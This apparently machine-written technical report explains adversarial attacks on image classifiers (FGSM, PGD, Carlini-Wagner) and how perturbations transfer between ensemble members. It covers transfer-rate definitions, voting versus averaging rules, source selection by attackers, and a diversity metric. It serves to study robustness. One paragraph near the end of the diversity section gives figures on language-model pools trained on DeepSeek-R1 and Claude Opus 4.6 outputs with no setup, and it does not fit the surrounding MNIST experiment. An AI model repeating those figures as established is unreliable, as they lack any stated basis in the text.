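# How adversarial perturbations transfer between the members of a neural network ensemble, and how transfer changes with attack strength

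## Adversarial perturbations, PGD and ensembles

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a neural network give the wrong answer. An ensemble is a group of networks for the same task whose outputs are combined into a single answer. Suppose all five image classifiers in an ensemble correctly label a photograph of a dog. An attacker alters the photograph, too faintly for a person to notice, in the way that most misleads the first network. That network now outputs "cat", but the other four still output "dog", and so does the ensemble. This report examines how many of the other four networks also go wrong when the attacker may change each pixel two or four times as much, and at what point the ensemble goes wrong too.

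*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) attacked each of ten image classifiers of roughly equal quality and tested the altered images on all ten. Each attack was highly effective against its target but transferred poorly to the other nine. Using an ensemble does not always provide this kind of protection, however. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) listed model averaging among the techniques that do little to reduce a model's vulnerability. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) studied detectors of malicious network traffic and found that attacks transferred from other models still succeeded at a rate of 0.55 against an ensemble that averaged probabilities and 0.60 against one that used a majority vote. These results are hard to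 compare without knowing how large the perturbations were and which networks the attacker had access to.

Some definitions first. A classifier takes an input x, here the list of pixel values in an image, and produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the classifier's label is the class with the highest one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

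Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss −log p_y, which is large when the network assigns a low probability p_y to the correct class y. Backpropagation computes how the loss depends on each weight, and it can also compute how the loss depends on each pixel. These pixel sensitivities form the input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y). If a pixel's entry is positive, brightening the pixel a little raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening the pixel does. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

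The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong class, z_y − max z_i over all i other than y. It is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. When it is zero, the image is on the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the top two classes tie. An adversarial perturbation δ is a small vector that makes the margin negative when added to an image x.

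Small random changes almost never make a network misclassify an image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), which named adversarial examples and discovered that they often transfer to other networks, compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero.

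### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the perturbation δ. Without this limit, an attack could replace an image of a dog with one of a cat. Interpreting a value of ε requires knowing the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of δ, and the scale of the pixel values.

Two norms matter here. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set them out on pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1:

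$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel value change by up to ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them. The sizes of the two budgets can't be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph from one of ten classes) holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing each by 0.031 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. The customary ℓ2 budget for these images is 0.5, judging by the tests in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Spread evenly, that allows a change of only 0.009 per value, so for changes that cover the whole image it is much tighter than an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

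Szegedy and colleagues used another measure, the root-mean-square change per pixel. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the ℓ2 length is 28 (the square root of 784) times this value. Their 0.06 is therefore an ℓ2 change of about 1.7.

The pixel scale causes more confusion than the norm. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while networks usually receive values from 0 to 1. Authors give perturbation budgets on either scale, so "8/255", "0.031" and "8" all mean the same budget.

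| On the 0–1 scale | On the 0–255 scale | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1 | The smallest change an 8-bit image can store |
| 0.008 | 2 | A common step size for attacks on CIFAR-10 |
| 0.016 | 4 | ImageNet photographs, in the tests of Croce and Hein |
| 0.031 | 8 | CIFAR-10, in the same tests |
| 0.063 | 16 | A budget that authors often write simply as 16 |
| 0.25 | 64 | MNIST digits, in the work of Goodfellow and colleagues |
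| 0.3 | 77 | MNIST digits, in the tests of Croce and Hein |

A few well-known values of ε are on neither scale. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate their method with ε = 0.007, which they describe as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after conversion to the number range of GoogLeNet, the network they attack. On the 0–1 scale, that bit is 0.004. Their ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 applies to preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it isn't a tenth of the range from black to white.

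Even on the same pixel scale and in the same norm, ε = 0.25 on MNIST and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the large MNIST budget on the grounds that each pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate a good deal of grey in between, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. A photograph keeps much of its content in fine gradations of colour, and shifting every value by 0.25 would obscure many of them.

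The strength of an attack with budget ε depends on the ratio of ε to the change needed to fool the network. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would make undefended networks assign an image to a randomly chosen wrong class. The average was 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.25 on MNIST is about 1.6 times the average, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is about 2.4 times, so the CIFAR-10 budget allows a stronger attack even though it is about eight times smaller. The ratios will differ for other networks, particularly those trained to resist attack.

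### From one gradient step to PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack that uses the input gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at it by considering linear models. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x. A perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the score increases most when every pixel with a positive weight is raised by ε and every pixel with a negative weight is lowered by ε. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score then increases by εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays fixed, so a change too small to see can have a large effect on the output for an image with many pixels.

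A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss is close to it, with the input gradient in the role of the weights. Hence the attack:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one gradient computation. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network (a deeper design whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

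The weakness of the method is that the gradient at x describes the loss near x. Once the image has moved, the best direction may be a different one, and a single step of full size takes no notice. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Croce and Hein trace the attack to Kurakin and colleagues and to Madry and colleagues, and call it the most popular method for testing robustness. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

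$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where η is the step size and P is the projection. The projection returns any image that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞ that is plain clipping: a pixel that has gone beyond its original value plus or minus ε goes back to that limit, and a pixel below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1. For ℓ2, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε, and the steps follow the gradient itself instead of its sign.

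Under PGD with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, a pixel with an original value of 0.500 can move between 0.469 and 0.531. If the gradient at this pixel stays positive, the first four steps take it to 0.508, 0.516, 0.524 and 0.531. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 0.531. It stays there as long as the gradient remains positive. If the sign flips at a later step because changes in the other pixels have altered this pixel's effect on the loss, the pixel moves back down to 0.524.

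*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) ran PGD between the members of a CIFAR-10 ensemble with this budget and step size, for 20 steps. Four steps are enough to reach the edge of the budget. The other sixteen let the attack revise which pixels it pushes up and which it pushes down, which FGSM cannot do.

Two refinements to PGD are common. A random start begins the run at a random point inside the allowed region instead of at the original image, where the gradient may point in an unhelpful direction. Restarts repeat the whole run from several random points, and an image counts as withstanding the attack only if every run fails.

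### Attacks that look for the smallest change

PGD uses its whole budget. If the image crosses the decision boundary at the third of twenty steps, the remaining steps keep raising the loss, and the image ends up well inside the region of a wrong class. Minimum-distortion attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and they stop just past the boundary.

The original attack was of this type. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r of least ℓ2 length for which the network outputs a chosen wrong label l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a sum:

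$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\, l)$$

The loss here is computed for the chosen wrong label l, and a low loss means that the network assigns that label. The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. They solved this problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, and searched over values of c for a small perturbation that still produced the label l.

Carlini and Wagner kept the structure and replaced the loss. They compared seven candidates and found that the attack needed three times as much distortion with the worst as with the best. The loss they chose is close to a margin. It is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class t, with a minimum of −κ.

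$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With κ = 0, going beyond the decision boundary brings no further benefit, so the rest of the optimisation shrinks the perturbation. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target class leads by κ, which requires a larger perturbation. The search for a good c used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, far more computation than the single step of FGSM. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) likewise describes FGSM as the faster attack and this one as the more powerful. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ version changed the label of a standard network to any desired class by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel.

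The difference between the two families matters a good deal for transfer. An image that has barely crossed one network's boundary has a margin just below zero on that network, and a second network whose boundary lies a little further out will still classify it correctly. PGD with a large budget can push the margin on the first network far below zero. Two studies that both report a successful attack on member 1 may therefore have tested the other members on very different images.

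### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated budget. Both qualifications matter. An attack that fails on an image has not shown the image to be safe, because a better attack might have succeeded, so a measured robust accuracy is only ever an upper bound on the true worst case. (A minimum-distortion attack that always found the true minimum would give the robust accuracy at every budget in one go: simply count the images whose smallest successful change exceeds ε.)

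Adversarial training has the best record of any defence under such tests. The developer computes perturbations against the network's current weights throughout training and trains on the perturbed images. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, the error rate of their maxout network on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Measured robust accuracy can depend strongly on the choice of attack. Croce and Hein's test suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings (two self-adjusting versions of PGD, a minimum-distortion attack, and a random search that uses no gradients) and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences. It lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 of the 49 deterministic models they tested, in 13 cases by more than ten percentage points. The CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues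 trained adversarially, which classifies 87.14% of unaltered images correctly, held up comparatively well. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 44.04% under AutoAttack, compared with the published 47.04%. The same group's corresponding MNIST network kept 88.50% at a budget almost ten times as large, which is another reason not to compare values of ε across datasets.

### How an ensemble is made and how it decides

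Identical networks would all fail on the same image, so an ensemble needs members that differ. The easiest way to make them differ is to randomize their training. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) trains each network independently, from its own random initial weights and on examples in its own random order, and recommends using five networks. Developers can also give the members different portions of the data or different architectures. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) links an ensemble's accuracy and robustness to how much its members disagree.

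There are three common ways to turn M outputs into one label. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) writes out two of them, averaged probabilities and the majority vote. With equal weights, and with p_m(y|x) for the probability that member m gives to class y, they are

$$\mathrm{AVG}(x) = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y|x)$$

$$\mathrm{MV}(x) = \arg\max_y \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} p_m(y'|x)\,\big]$$

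The symbol 𝟙[·] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the second formula counts votes. The remaining option is to average the logits, before the softmax. The choice of method affects accuracy even on unaltered inputs. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), which combined networks for different kinds of input, got its best results by averaging logits at every ensemble size from 2 to 8. A vote depends less on any single network's output, as *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) points out, but it discards each member's confidence.

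Under attack, that loss of information can be an advantage. In a simplified version of the dog example, "dog" and "cat" are the only classes. The attacker has pushed the first member's probability for "dog" down to 0.0001, while the other four members each give it 0.80. Majority voting correctly chooses "dog" by four to one. Averaging the probabilities also gives the right answer, with 0.64 for "dog". Summing the logits wrongly chooses "cat" by 3.67, because the first member favours "cat" by 9.21 and the other four each favour "dog" by only 1.39.

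Averaging probabilities also fails when the other members are unsure. If the other four give "dog" 0.55 each and the first gives it 0.01, the average is 0.44, and only majority voting still returns "dog". In an ensemble of M members, one member can shift an averaged probability by at most 1/M and a vote count by one, but it can shift an averaged logit without limit. In both examples the attack changed the label of a single member. The wrong label did not transfer, yet the ensemble failed under at least one of the rules. If a study records only the ensemble's final answer, readers cannot distinguish this kind of failure from one in which several members were wrong together.

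### Stronger in which sense, and against whom

In the literature, "a stronger attack" can mean either a larger perturbation budget, which lets the attacker change the image more, or more optimisation effort within the same budget, through more steps, more restarts or a better choice of loss.

Even at a fixed budget, the effort put into an attack can greatly change the measured robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, which classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, at a budget of 0.031. Their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy at 79.67%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22% at the same budget. The network's logits are so large that the probability of the correct class is almost 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss therefore rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by a constant,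 which doesn't change the network's decisions, made ordinary PGD work again. So when transfer between members rises or falls as an attack "gets stronger", it matters a great deal whether the experimenter varied the budget or the effort.

Attacks also differ in their target. In a single-member attack, the attacker computes the perturbation from one network, the source member, and then applies it to the whole ensemble. *CEAR* (2026), a recent ensemble defence, tests transfer this way, attacking one network at a time and measuring the success rate across the ensemble. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) explains why an ensemble might withstand such an attack. If perturbations seldom transfer between members, the members are unlikely all to be wrong at once, and the ensemble can still decide correctly. The same paper also notes that some members yield perturbations that transfer better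 than others, and that an attacker can choose the member whose perturbations transfer best.

An attacker who knows every member of an ensemble does not need to rely on transfer. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) assumes such an attacker, with full access to all the networks and to the way the ensemble combines them. This attacker can use a joint attack, which computes one perturbation from several or all members together, for instance by combining their logits or their losses. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) credits these two strategies to Dong and colleagues. A single-member attack measures how far the members' weaknesses overlap, but it is much less useful for judging how safe the ensemble is, because it leaves out the attacker with the best chance of breaking it.

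## How transfer within an ensemble is measured

To measure transfer, an experimenter attacks each member in turn and tests the altered images on all the others. The results go into a transfer matrix, a table with one row per source member and one column per target member. Each entry is a transfer rate. Let δᵢ be the perturbation that an attack computes from member i for an image x with correct label y, and let f_j(x) be the label that member j gives. The transfer rate from i to j is then

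$$T_{ij} = \frac{\#\{x : f_i(x+\delta_i) \neq y \ \text{and}\ f_j(x+\delta_i) \neq y\}}{\#\{x : f_i(x+\delta_i) \neq y\}}$$

where # stands for the number of images. Under this definition the diagonal is always 100%. The average of the other entries in a row shows how well perturbations from that source transfer, and the average of a column shows how vulnerable that target is to perturbations from the rest. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) calls these properties transmissibility and receivability, although it computes them as the Euclidean lengths of the row and column instead of averages. The matrix need not be symmetric, because attacks on members i and j produce different images.

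### From pairs of members to the whole ensemble

The matrix compares members two at a time, but an ensemble's answer depends on how many members are wrong about the same image. Two other rates cover all members at once. The all-member fooling rate is the share of attacked images that every member gets wrong. The ensemble failure rate is the share for which the combined answer is wrong, so it also depends on the rule for combining outputs.

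An invented example with three members shows how much these measures can differ. PGD on member 1 produces 100 images that fool it. Of these, 40 also fool member 2, 30 fool member 3, and 22 fool both. The transfer rates from member 1 are therefore 40% and 30%, with a mean of 35%. A majority vote fails when at least one of the other two members is also wrong, which happens on 40 + 30 − 22 = 48 images. This count includes three-way splits, in which the two wrong members give different wrong labels. All three members are wrong on 22 images, compared with an expected 100 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 if the failures of members 2 and 3 were independent.

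The same two transfer rates are compatible with very different outcomes for the ensemble:

| Images that fool both member 2 and member 3 | Mean transfer rate | Majority vote fails | All members wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 70 | 0 |
| 12 (independent failures) | 35% | 58 | 12 |
| 22 (the example) | 35% | 48 | 22 |
| 30 (the most possible) | 35% | 40 | 30 |

When one of three members is already wrong, more overlap between the other two members' errors makes unanimous failure more common but a failed vote less common. A single further error loses the vote, so fewer votes fail when the errors fall on the same images. In larger ensembles, more overlap can instead make failed votes more common. Suppose an attack on one of five members transfers to each of the other four at a rate of 10%. The vote fails if at least two of those four are wrong, which happens on about 5% of images if their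 errors are independent and on 10% if the errors coincide completely.

Averaging probabilities gives another failure rate. The vote is correct on all 52 images that fool only member 1, but averaging can fail on some of them if the other members have low confidence, as in the dog example. With two classes, once PGD has pushed member 1's probability for the correct class close to zero, the other two members' probabilities for that class must average more than 0.75 for the ensemble to be correct. In an ensemble of five, the other four must average more than 0.625.

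Averaging can also give the right answer when the vote fails, as when the three members assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.95 to the correct class, for an average of 0.60. The failure rate under averaging can therefore be higher or lower than the 48% for the vote, and the transfer matrix doesn't determine either rate.

### Choices that change the reported rate

Papers compute transfer rates in different ways, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* warns that the lack of a standard framework can bias comparisons between attacks. To see how much the choice matters, suppose the 100 images in the example came from an attack on 125 test images, all of which member 1 originally classified correctly. After the attack, member 2 misclassifies 40 of the 100 images that fooled member 1 and 5 of the other 25. It had already misclassified 8 of those 40 and 2 of those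 5 before the attack.

| Images in the denominator | Images that count as transfers | Rate from member 1 to member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Those that fooled member 1 | Those that also fool member 2 | 40/100 = 40.0% |
| All attacked images | Those that fool member 2 | 45/125 = 36.0% |
| Those that fooled member 1 and that member 2 had right before | Those that now fool member 2 | 32/92 = 34.8% |
| Those that member 2 had right before | Those that now fool member 2 | 35/115 = 30.4% |
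| All attacked images | Those that both had right before and both have wrong now | 32/125 = 25.6% |

All five calculations have some basis in the literature. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the one in the top row as the most popular. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) uses the stricter version that gives 34.8%, and also reports the target's accuracy on all the altered images, which would be 64% here. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) counts every image that the target originally classified correctly, whether or not the attack fooled the source. The last row uses the condition from *TRS* (2021) that both networks must be right before the attack and wrong after it.

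Counting only the images that fooled the source separates transfer from the success of the original attack. This matters most when the source is hard to fool. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran ten steps of PGD at 4/255 on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The attack on one of them, a ResNet-50, fooled it on only 32.2% of the images, and the same altered images fooled a vision transformer 8.4% of the time. Among the images that fooled the ResNet-50, the transfer rate could be as high as 26%. However, counting this way means that each row of the matrix covers a different set of images. If PGD succeeds against a robust source only on images that are easy to misclassify, other networks will probably misclassify many of them too, and attacks on that source will appear to transfer unusually well.

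Removing images that the target already misclassified keeps ordinary mistakes from counting as transfers. Wang and colleagues use only images that every system in the comparison classified correctly, 500 in most of their tests, so that all the results cover the same images. This probably also removes many images close to a decision boundary, whose classifications are the easiest to change, so the measured rates may understate transfer in ordinary use.

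A transfer rate also depends on how robust the target is, so Wang and colleagues divide it by the rate at which a direct attack fools the target. In their tests, perturbations from a Swin-B network fooled the ResNet-50 more than three times as often as a ConvNeXt-B, on 7.0% of images compared with 2.2%. Direct attacks fooled those two targets on 32.2% and 14.2% of images, so the adjusted rates are 22% and 15%. Most of the difference came from the greater robustness of the ConvNeXt-B. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) also tries to separate the usefulness of a source from the robustness of the target, and treats attack success as a function of perturbation size.

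Large perturbations may also make images harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues argue that perturbations of 16/255, a common budget in transfer studies, can disrupt an image's content enough to cause errors in many networks, even if those networks share no particular weakness. Their main remedy is a smaller budget. They also test whether the target network gives a wrong label chosen in advance, which general damage to the image is unlikely to produce.

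A simple control is to add random noise of equal size to the same images. If noise fools member 2 on 6 of the 100 images in the example, the 40% transfer rate is mostly due to the direction of the perturbation, but if noise fools it on 35, direction accounts for very little of that rate. The noise must match the perturbation in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. PGD tends to change many pixels by the full budget ε, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has only about 58% of the ℓ2 norm it would have if every pixel changed by ε. Adding either +ε or −ε at random to each pixel avoids this mismatch.

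### An attacker who chooses the source

*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* reports a transfer matrix with very uneven rows. The experiment used 15 small convolutional networks of the same design. One was trained on ordinary MNIST digits, and each of the others was trained on digits changed by a different reversible transformation, such as a shift, flip or rotation. To attack a network, the experimenters applied its transformation to a test image, ran up to 100 iterations of PGD at ε = 0.3, and reversed the transformation. They then tested the altered image on the other networks, applying each network's own transformation first.

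PGD fooled every source on at least 4,958 of the 5,000 test images, so it makes little difference here that the matrix counts only images that fooled the source. This extract shows four of the 15 networks, and the last column gives the average over all 14 possible targets:

| Source | Target: original | Target: shift top left | Target: shift bottom left | Target: shift bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
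| Original digits | 100% | 48.8% | 69.7% | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Shift top left | 70.7% | 100% | 80.7% | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| Shift bottom left | 47.2% | 44.7% | 100% | 63.1% | 53.2% |
| Shift bottom right | 40.9% | 29.7% | 61.2% | 100% | 47.9% |

The averages by source range from 47.9% for the bottom-right network to 76.8% for the top-left one. (The paper's text gives 76.18% and 34.59% as averages for two sources, but its table lists both as rates for single pairs.) The matrix is far from symmetric. Perturbations from the top-left network fooled the bottom-right network 65.1% of the time, compared with 29.7% in the other direction. The top-left network was also relatively hard to fool, with perturbations from the other networks succeeding 45% of the time on average.

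The same study combined the 14 transformed networks into an ensemble and measured its accuracy on the images from each single-member attack. Without an attack, accuracy was 99.7% under all three combining rules in this table:

| Source of the perturbation | Average transfer rate | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, averaged probabilities | Accuracy, averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift bottom right | 47.9% | 53.8% | 51.8% | 40.4% |
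| Flip horizontal | 61.7% | 35.9% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Shift top left | 76.8% | 16.7% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| Original digits (not a member) | 65.9% | 33.2% | 31.5% | 30.6% |

Attacking a randomly chosen member lowers the majority vote's accuracy to 39% on average, while attacking the top-left network lowers it to 16.7%. An attacker can find a good source by attacking each member on just 100 images and measuring how often the others still answer correctly. A study that tests a single arbitrary source, or reports only the average over sources, can therefore make an ensemble look much safer than it is against an attacker who chooses the source this way.

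The results for averaged logits support the earlier point about confident errors. When the attack targeted the horizontal-flip network, which is in the ensemble, averaging logits gave accuracy 22 percentage points lower than majority vote. The gap was under 3 points when the source was the network trained on the original digits, which is not in the ensemble. This is probably because PGD produces its most extreme logits on the source network, and those logits enter the average only if the source is a member.

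Even this detailed matrix doesn't show how often all members were wrong at the same time. For perturbations from the top-left network, that rate could be anywhere from zero to 65.1%. The upper limit is the lowest transfer rate to another member in that row. If the members failed independently, the rate would be about 3%.

The top-left network was the best source under all four attacks, but transfer rates depended heavily on the attack. Average rates ranged from 35% to 60% for FGSM, from 4% to 14% for the Carlini and Wagner attack, and from 1% to 4% for DeepFool, another minimum-distortion attack. The majority vote's accuracy never fell below 97.7% on the Carlini and Wagner images, as one would expect from attacks that stop just past the source's decision boundary.

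Adding 14 more networks trained on irreversibly transformed digits, such as blurred or compressed ones, raised accuracy under PGD by less than ten percentage points, and adding still more brought little further improvement. A joint attack that averaged PGD perturbations from all 14 original members lowered majority-vote accuracy to 15.3%, with its relative ℓ2 perturbation size capped at about half that of the single-member attacks.

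Choosing a source can help an attacker much more when the attacker chooses again for every image. Mamede and colleagues tested 60 deepfake detectors against one another at 8/255. Under a version of AutoAttack, the average transfer rate was only 7.21%. The rate was 91.90% when they counted an image as a success if a perturbation from any of the other 59 detectors fooled the target. It fell to 29.71% when they excluded sources that shared the target's network design or its complete set of manipulated training images. They describe the last two figures as upper bounds, because an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which perturbation to use.

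### How many different inputs an attacker needs

Fooling a group of networks can take a single perturbation for all of them, a separate one for each, or some number in between. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for this range, called Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR). SAR is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together fool a given share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. The models need not belong to one ensemble.

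Take a pool of M models and one image x. For each altered image x′ within the budget, let C(x′) be the set of models that it fools. If the attacker wants to fool a share c of the pool, the measure is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_c(x) = \frac{1}{M}\,\min_V \Big\{\, |V| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x')\Big| \geq cM \Big\}$$

where V is a collection of altered versions of x. A model counts if at least one image in V fools it. With 20 models and c = 0.85, the attacker has to fool 17. If one altered image fools all 17, the value is 1/20, or 0.05. If 17 models each need an image of their own, it is 0.85. When no collection is sufficient, the definition sets the value to 1. Experimenters then average over many images.

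A low value means that a few inputs can fool most of the pool. A high value can mean either that the models fail on different inputs or that some of them hardly fail at all. The lowest possible value for a pool of M models is 1/M, so values from pools of different sizes are not directly comparable.

Finding the smallest collection exactly would require searching through all combinations of possible perturbations, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it with a greedy procedure:

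1. Run a joint attack on all the models in the pool.
2. Keep the resulting image if it fools at least one model, and remove the models it fools.
3. Run a new joint attack on the remaining models, and repeat until the removed models make up the required share.

If a joint attack fools none of the models, the procedure attacks one remaining model alone, and makes no further attempts on that model if this attack also fails.

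The result is an upper bound on the true value. If the procedure finds four images that together fool 17 models, the true minimum is four or fewer. If it never reaches the required share, it returns 1, the highest possible value. The estimate can be too high because the attack missed a more effective image, or because the greedy procedure selected more images than necessary. Suppose that in a pool of six models, image A fools models 1 to 3, image B fools models 4 to 6, and image C fools models 2 to 5. A and B together fool all six. The greedy procedure takes C first because it fools the most models, then needs A for model 1 and B for model 6, so it uses three images instead of two.

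Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on this overestimate. Let k* be the true minimum number of images, k̂ the greedy result, and τ the number of models that must fail. Suppose that each joint attack fools at least a fraction α of the remaining models that the best possible image would fool. Then

$$k^* \leq \hat{k} \leq \Big(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\Big)\,k^*$$

For τ = 17 and a perfect attack (α = 1), the estimate is at most 3.8 times the true value. At α = 0.5, the bound rises to 6.7 times. Because nobody can observe α in practice, the paper treats the theorem as a guide to the sources of error, not as a certificate.

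For their MNIST experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained three pools of 20 classifiers. The low-diversity pool consisted of networks with one hidden layer that differed only in their random initial weights. The medium-diversity pool kept this architecture but varied the training data and settings. The high-diversity pool also varied the architecture, with 16 convolutional networks and 4 networks with one hidden layer. Average accuracy on unaltered digits was 98.0%, 98.3% and 99.2%, respectively. The joint attack was PGD on the average loss of the remaining models, with 40 steps and three random starts. A model counted as fooled when its prediction differed from its prediction for the unaltered image.

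At ε = 0.05 the high-diversity pool had a substantially higher SAR than the other two, and it kept its advantage at larger budgets. This may be because its members have different weaknesses, but they may also be harder to fool individually, since this pool is mostly convolutional and the others have no convolutional networks. SAR alone can't separate these two effects.

A further experiment is easier to interpret because it compared the same models before and after additional training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a larger network, a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 99.5%, and used it to label 240,000 images of handwritten digits. They then trained the 20 models of the high-diversity pool on these labels. After this training, an attacker needed substantially fewer distinct inputs to fool 85% of the pool, because the same inputs fooled more of the models. The success rate of attacks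 on individual models did not change noticeably. Because the models shared both the ResNet-18's labels and the new images, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the change.

Training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 lowered the average estimate for compromising every model in the pool by 5.8% with six language models and by 24.8% with eight. Further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 brought the total decline to 46.9% with six models and 29.4% with eight.

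## Why a small perturbation can fool one member and not the others

A perturbation that lowers one member's margin as much as possible usually lowers the other members' margins by less, and it can raise them. The difference depends on how similar the members are in which pixels affect their margins and in which direction. For linear members, a short calculation gives the exact perturbation size at which each one fails.

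### Linear members

Suppose there are two classes, and member j computes its margin as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, w_j·x + b_j. Let m_j be its margin on the unaltered image. The fast gradient sign attack on member i changes the image by −ε·sign(w_i), and PGD ends at the same perturbation, because the gradient of a linear member is the same everywhere. (I.e. as long as no pixel reaches 0 or 1.) The attack changes the margin of member j to

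$$m_j - \varepsilon\,\big(w_j \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\big)$$

If the product in brackets is positive, member j fails once

$$\varepsilon > \frac{m_j}{w_j \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w_i)}$$

If the product is zero or negative, member j never fails, however large the budget. When member j is itself the source, the product is the sum of its absolute weights, which is the largest value any pattern of signs can give. So a perturbation computed from another member can't lower member j's margin faster than one computed from member j itself.

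In a simple example, three members classify an image of 20 pixels. Every weight has magnitude 1/20, and every member has a margin of 0.01. Member 1 has only positive weights. Member 2 has negative weights only on pixels 1 to 5, and member 3 has them only on pixels 6 to 13. A direct attack on any member makes it fail at ε = 0.01.

The attack on member 3 lowers 12 pixels and raises the other 8. Because member 1 has positive weights everywhere, its margin falls by ε(12 − 8)/20 = 0.2ε, and it fails at ε = 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. Member 2's weights have the same sign as member 3's on 7 pixels and the opposite sign on 13, so its margin rises by 0.3ε. By the time member 1 fails, member 2's margin has grown from 0.01 to 0.025.

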